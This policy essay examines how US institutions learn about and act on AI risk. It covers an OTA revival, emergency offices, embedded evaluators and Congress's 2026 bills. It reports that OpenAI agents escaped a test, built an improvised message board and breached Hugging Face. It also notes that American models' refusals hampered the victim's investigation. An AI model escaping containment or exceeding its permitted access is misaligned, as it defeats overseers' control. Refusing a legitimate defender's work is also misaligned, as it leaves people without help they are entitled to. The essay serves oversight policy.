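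Congress once had a better place to keep such knowledge, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which employed specialists from 1972 to 1995 to study new technologies for members of both parties. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, governed it. Its staff brought together experts who disagreed, and its reports set out options instead of recommending one. A similar office could help members today who hear only from alarmed scientists or only from companies.

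The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how the office's board members at first had their own aides working inside it. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's senior Republican had quit and Congress had cut the office's budget. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and a new director kept the office out of partisan disputes. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and the office refused. An office that examined a security agency's claim about what an AI model had broken into would need the same independence.

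A Republican majority closed the OTA in 1995 as part of spending cuts. Erica Goldman, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists article, thinks the underlying cause was that too few members used the office. In her view, members could trust its work but often did not find it relevant to their decisions. If she is right, a new office that published excellent studies of AI could still be closed for the same reason.

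On 29 October 2026 five representatives, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to restore the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, the lead sponsor, said Congress could not "continue flying blind into the future", according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Congress still has some technology advice, since its auditors at the GAO and its research service have taken over some of the office's work.

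The bill would require answers to members' questions within two weeks (Will, 2026: *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). This could help with Goldman's problem, because members are more likely to use an answer that arrives before a vote. If a member had asked on 21 July 2026 what the Hugging Face breach meant, the answer would have been due by 4 August. That would be soon enough to prepare for a hearing, but much too slow during an emergency.

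Some staff would be scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. They would bring recent knowledge of AI, but the office would also need longer-serving staff who remember what it told Congress in the past and whether it was right. The bill does not specify a budget. The latest request was for $6 million, which would pay for about 46 fellows at Horizon's rates, or for a much smaller group of specialists with support staff, offices and secure computers. Similar bills have failed, and this one will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January.

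### Offices that look for danger

Members who don't know what to ask get little help from an office that only answers questions. Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness office whose staff would actively look for threats, forecast dangerous capabilities, talk regularly to AI companies, write emergency plans, coordinate agencies and alert the president. The office would employ experts in AI, risk management, emergency preparedness and defence, so it is the only proposal here that clearly includes all three skills. Wasil and colleagues also want at least one government hotline to have staff who can recognise an AI emergency, so that an engineer who calls with a concern doesn't have to explain why it matters.

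Their model was the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Congress created it in December 2022, after COVID-19, and it opened the next year. In 2025 the Trump administration left it with almost no staff. Something similar had happened in 2018, when the National Security Council merged its pandemic team into a larger group less than two years before COVID-19. Former officials still argue about how much the merger mattered.

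A serious problem for the AI proposal is that Congress can require an office to exist, but the president decides how many people work there and whether anyone listens to them. Interest in a disaster also fades faster than the risk of another one. Congress could help protect the office by giving it its own budget, requiring a yearly public report and asking the GAO to check how many posts were filled. It could also give some of the forecasting to Congress's own technology office, whose staff a president couldn't cut.

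Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, called for a weekly AI risks council in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (August 2026). The council would need neither a new agency nor a new law. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet with the government's top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese models, and ask what the "most dangerous plausible story" behind them could be.

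After each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in its knowledge and steps to reduce the risks. One senior White House official would receive it and could order more testing, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly draws on CISA's earlier collaboration with technology companies, in which participants shared information but had no fixed meeting schedule and no obligation to act.

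About eight of these meetings would have taken place between the first warning signs at OpenAI in late May 2026 and the company's announcement in July. But OpenAI's representative might not have known about the signs, since even the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. The council would work much better if companies had to bring a list of every case where an agent broke the rules of a test, however trivial it seemed.

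A council that looks for the most dangerous plausible scenario will find one every week. After a year, the official who reads the assessments may stop worrying, so each scenario should come with a probability and a date by which someone will check it. Easterly's list of members also doesn't mention emergency managers, who would know whether hospitals could carry out the council's advice. The next president could end the council without legislation, because no law would be needed to create it.

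### Inspectors and guests inside the companies

All these bodies would depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing government auditors inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors at power plants. These inspectors watch operations and talk to staff every day, and they move to another site after a few years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. Auditors at AI companies would have access to security information, attend company meetings and interview employees about safety.

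In late 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators access on terms the companies set. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

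| | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR staff at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A government regulator | A nonprofit | Four private organisations |
| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's agreement | OpenAI's agreement, within a set scope |
| Company's control over reports | The regulator decides what to publish | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
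| If they find a danger | The regulator can order the plant to shut down | They can warn Anthropic and publish | They can warn OpenAI and publish |

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is therefore only partly right. Those examiners work for agencies that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and METR can do neither. Redactions can also remove a lot, as they did from METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic. The scope of an agreement matters as much, since OpenAI's terms excluded the earliest warning signs from the outside study of the Hugging Face breach.

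Private assessors are already available, whereas a government inspectorate would have to be created. METR and Apollo Research employ people who have spent years thinking about how models might escape control, and whom a government would struggle to hire. An assessor working at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the message board in conversation and immediately understood why it mattered. The assessor could have told OpenAI's managers and, if they did nothing, written a report that the company could ask to delay. A government inspector with the same knowledge could have called a regulator the same day, if Congress had created one with the power to stop the test. Until it does, lawmakers could at least require companies to let private assessors report urgent dangers directly to CAISI, without waiting for the companies to approve the wording.

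## Whether awareness has led to action

Even if private assessors could report dangers directly to CAISI, their reports would be useful only if someone in government acted on them. An official may hear of a threat without understanding it, understand it but misjudge how serious or how close it is, or judge it well and still do nothing. These outcomes are easy to confuse.

| What the official has done | Good evidence | Weaker evidence that can look similar |
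|---|---|---|
| Heard of the threat | Names it in a survey without prompting | Received an invitation to a briefing |
| Understood it | Explains how the harm would happen, and picks the real warnings out of a pile of incident reports | Repeats a campaigner's phrase |
| Judged it correctly | Makes forecasts that score well, or chooses a remedy that would have worked in a real case | Agrees with famous experts |
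| Acted | Helps pass a law, spends money, gives an order or changes a plan | Sponsors a bill that no committee takes up |

As an invented example, suppose 90% of the officials who could act on a threat have heard of it, half of those understand it, half of those judge it correctly, and a fifth of those act. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.5% of the officials act. Telling the other 10% about the threat would raise this only to 5%, while doubling the share who act on a correct judgement would raise it to 9%. A campaign that counts only how many officials it has reached could therefore be working on the step where improvement would help least.

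Governments can also act without the earlier steps. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office. The administration did not show outsiders that it had judged the danger correctly.

### Trials with policymakers

Some of the best evidence that information leads officials to act comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs in response. In the other, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier studies had found to be a simple way to get more people to pay.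 Attending the session made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters more than a year later.

Officials do not always weigh evidence well. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by development banks to predict the effects of aid programmes, then revise their predictions after seeing results from real evaluations. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and took too little account of how uncertain each result was.

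Ignoring uncertainty can lead an official badly astray. Suppose an official expects AI to raise novices' success at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation (a measure of uncertainty) of 4. A trial then finds a rise of only 2 points. The weight that the official should give the trial is

weight = 4² / (4² + s²)

where s is the trial's own standard deviation. If the trial was large and s is 2, the weight is 0.8 and the official's estimate should fall to 3.6 points. If it was small and s is 8, the weight is 0.2 and the estimate should fall only to 8.4. An official who ignores the margin of error would move about as far in both cases, and would read too much into a small trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

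Strong evidence may also matter less than an office's habits. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones. They adopted 67% of changes to letters and messages they already sent, but only 12% of changes that required new ones. City officials had helped run the trials, so they had heard of the results.

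Less is known about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI policy and tracked who followed the links. Messages that told a story attracted about as much engagement as those that offered expert information, and both did better than a neutral message. Clicking a link shows interest at most. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers before and after ChatGPT became famous. Support for government regulation of AI rose from about 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, yet many officials still felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. No published trial seems to have tested whether briefing legislators about AI dangers changes what they do.

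The Brazilian result probably applies to other small decisions that an official can make alone. The mayors could send the letters on their own authority at little cost, and they had learned in the session exactly what to do. An emergency manager who adds three cloud companies' phone numbers to a plan is making a similar decision, although evidence from the American cities suggests that even here it helps if the plan already exists.

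Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as well as a majority in the House and the president's signature. Even if a briefing worked as well on senators as the session did on mayors, and raised support for a bill from 48 votes to 58, the bill would still fail. AI legislation also has organised opponents, and nobody can show senators a trial in which a similar law prevented a catastrophe.

### Congress from June to December 2026

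Warnings about AI threats reached the US Congress in 2026, but it had many other things to do and did not pass a law addressing them. Ignorance may explain this, but members may also have wanted different things, the White House may have obstructed it, or Congress may have run out of time.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What should happen next if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Members who learn about the danger act, and others don't | Briefings lead to votes, whoever is in power |
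| Disagreement over values | Well-informed members still want different laws | The argument continues, and the election decides who wins it |
| White House opposition | Republicans hold back or wait for the president | A bill passes when he relents or Congress can override him |
| The calendar | Members agree on a bill but have no time to vote | It passes soon after the election with few changes |

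Work on the most prominent bill began before the breach of Hugging Face. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission may have seen parts of it earlier, but such a fast reaction looks more like a settled disagreement over values than a failure to understand the dangers.

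Capitol Releases records that over the next seven weeks the sponsors narrowed the parts that would override state laws and sharpened those on audits and reporting. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The bill would place more requirements on larger companies, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and report catastrophic risks from models they use internally.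 The largest companies would have to give a licensed outside verifier access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding.

This would have closed some of the gaps the breach exposed, but perhaps not the most important one. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI might have had to report the break-in. It probably would not have had to report the odd behaviour its staff noticed in late May, when a warning would have been most useful. An emergency order would require a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and few people would have thought an improvised message board posed such a risk.

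The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, had a similar problem. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that it generally covers only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the government might not have been able to use the bill's powers in the incident that helped prompt it. Lack of knowledge best explains this gap. The sponsors knew that AI systems could escape, but the details of how these agents had done so were only just becoming public.

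By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on how companies contain their models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. But the House had little time left in session. In early September, Irwin counted six remaining weeks of House sessions, only one of them before the election, and found that requests for hearings had stalled over the summer recess. Members also had a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own campaigns to deal with.

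Much of this delay was due to the calendar, but it was also partly a choice. Republican leaders had just cut two weeks from the House schedule so that members could campaign, though they made time to pass a funding bill first.

The Senate came closer to agreement. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far it should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

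Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate's approach, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both know a great deal about the dangers, so another briefing was unlikely to settle their disagreement. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided even within their own parties.

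On 14 September, President Trump called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson's main worry was that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

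The White House had already been told about the breach and had restricted American models in June, so these remarks probably did not come from ignorance. In the same post, Trump boasted that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He may have misjudged the danger, but he was also defending the president's power to decide case by case. A senator who wanted a law could not change that position by explaining the Hugging Face breach to him again.

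His opposition did not end the talks. The day after the post, Senate majority leader John Thune said he was still working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, rejected the word "hoax", although he was retiring and had less to lose. But several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, which suggests that few felt much pressure to act.

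Senator John Kennedy proposed a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He said broader legislation would be "impossible" before the election and probably until the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). In a letter on 24 September, Senator Todd Young asked for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts to improve understanding of AI threats (Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The letter is the clearest sign that a senator thought people in government, in this case the executive branch, still knew too little.

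By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The order of events suggests that the disagreement came first, though there was then too little time to resolve it before the election. If senators had agreed on a text on 14 September, a committee could have approved it that month, but Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, doubted that any bill would get a floor vote.

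The day after the November elections, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need only four Senate Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Hashim expected a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027. Trump could still veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. On those numbers, with everyone voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

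Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because many different types of Democrats won. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That does not settle the party's disagreements, because voters angry about electricity bills may not care how laboratories contain their AI agents.

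On 1 December, Trahan (2026) announced a tougher version of the FRONTIER Act in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. The new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. Trahan had once thought the kind of requirements in her July bill were the best she could hope for under a Republican Congress, but she now called them "table stakes". This suggests that the election influenced her tougher proposal more than any new evidence did.

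### Was awareness the missing ingredient?

Those who think awareness was missing and is now arriving can point to how quickly Congress began to act once the danger became concrete. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that several bipartisan efforts appeared or were revived in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the risks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal told congressional leaders that the breaches had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. The bills also improved as members learned more. The July summary, for example, did not include a duty to report near misses, though such a duty might have brought OpenAI's May observations to the government.

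But Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill on testing AI in September 2025, ten months before the breach. At the Senate hearing of July 2023, Blumenthal had raised the lack of any duty to report unexpected dangers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also started early. On the opposite reading, enough members already knew enough, and the obstacle was a system that lets a few people block a bill. In September, one senator's objection stopped Kennedy's bill.

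California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI while Congress did not, although their legislators had no secret briefings that Congress lacked. Trahan says Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent safety audits. However, Democrats controlled all three states, so the difference between them and Congress could reflect party priorities as much as the obstacles in Washington.

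Congress can act on AI when its members agree. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the House had passed the bill with the ban in it. Striking out a provision is easier than creating a regulator, but the vote suggests that rules and deadlines matter most when members are divided. It is also too early to call the FRONTIER Act a failure. Only a few per cent of bills in any Congress become law, and this one was less than ten weeks old when the Senate talks stalled.

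The second reading better explains why the talks stalled, provided that "institutions" includes party disagreement and the president's veto. The first better explains what the bills contain and why so few members treated them as urgent. An aide could therefore be right that another briefing would not have produced a law in September, but still need that briefing to avoid drafting a kill-switch provision that excludes tests.

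Legislators may learn more from an incident than from any briefing, because they all hear about it in the same week and it shows them something specific. Even ControlAI's briefings reached only a small share of Congress. The breach also revealed problems that a briefer might not have thought to mention. According to the letter from Schiff's office, the breached company had to use a Chinese AI model to investigate because refusals made American models of little use. A senator who had asked only for stricter safeguards would have had to consider that such safeguards could also hinder the victim of an attack.

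People can dismiss a forecast as a sales pitch more easily than they can dismiss a break-in, but Trump's post showed that they can dismiss both. A shocking event also does not guarantee a law. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress did not pass a major gun safety law until 2022, after another school massacre, although senators had known about the problem for decades.

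Another drawback of learning from incidents is that the lessons are about the last thing that went wrong. Britain had prepared for influenza when COVID-19 arrived. Members who learned about AI only from the Hugging Face breach might write good rules for test environments but overlook the risk that a spy could copy a model's weights and run the model on computers the rules don't cover.
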